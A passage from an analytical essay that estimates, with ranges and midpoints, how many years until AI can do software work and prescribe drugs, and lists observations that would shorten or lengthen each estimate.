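| Approval | 0–1 | 3–15 |
| Total | 1–8 | 5–26 |
| Midpoint | 4.5 | 15.5 |

The ranges for the totals are too wide, because a total reaches either end only if every step goes quickly or every step goes slowly. If every value in a range is equally likely and the four terms are independent, there is about an 80% chance that the software total falls between 3 and 6 years and about the same chance that the prescribing total falls between 10 and 21. But the terms are probably linked. A serious accident could delay approval, raise the cost of insurance and make hospitals more cautious, so the true ranges should be somewhat wider than these.

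The steps can also overlap. If hospitals prepared their systems while regulators were still deciding, the wait would depend on the slower step, and the midpoint for prescribing would fall from 15.5 years to 11.5.

Different observations should change each term:

- For performance in software, the share of AI's changes that are still in use months later is more informative than a benchmark score. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself. For prescribing, the best evidence would be trials that compare AI's choices with doctors' choices for the same patients.
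- For cost, the figure to watch is the full price of an accepted result, including checking and failed attempts. A sharp rise in the price of renting chips should lengthen this term for both jobs, and cheap malpractice insurance for AI should shorten it for prescribing.
- For integration, a forecaster should look at how long new customers take to get from signing a contract to using AI every day. If that time drops from a year to a month, the range for software is far too long.
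- For approval, the range for prescribing should shrink if Utah extends its pilot to riskier drugs and other states copy it. It should grow if a patient comes to serious harm and Utah suspends the pilot.

AI that speeds up its own integration would shorten the wait by a larger fraction for software than for prescribing. Halving the integration time would cut the midpoint for software from 4.5 years to 3.25, or by more than a quarter. It would cut the midpoint for prescribing from 15.5 years to 13.5, or by about an eighth, because most of that wait is for approval.
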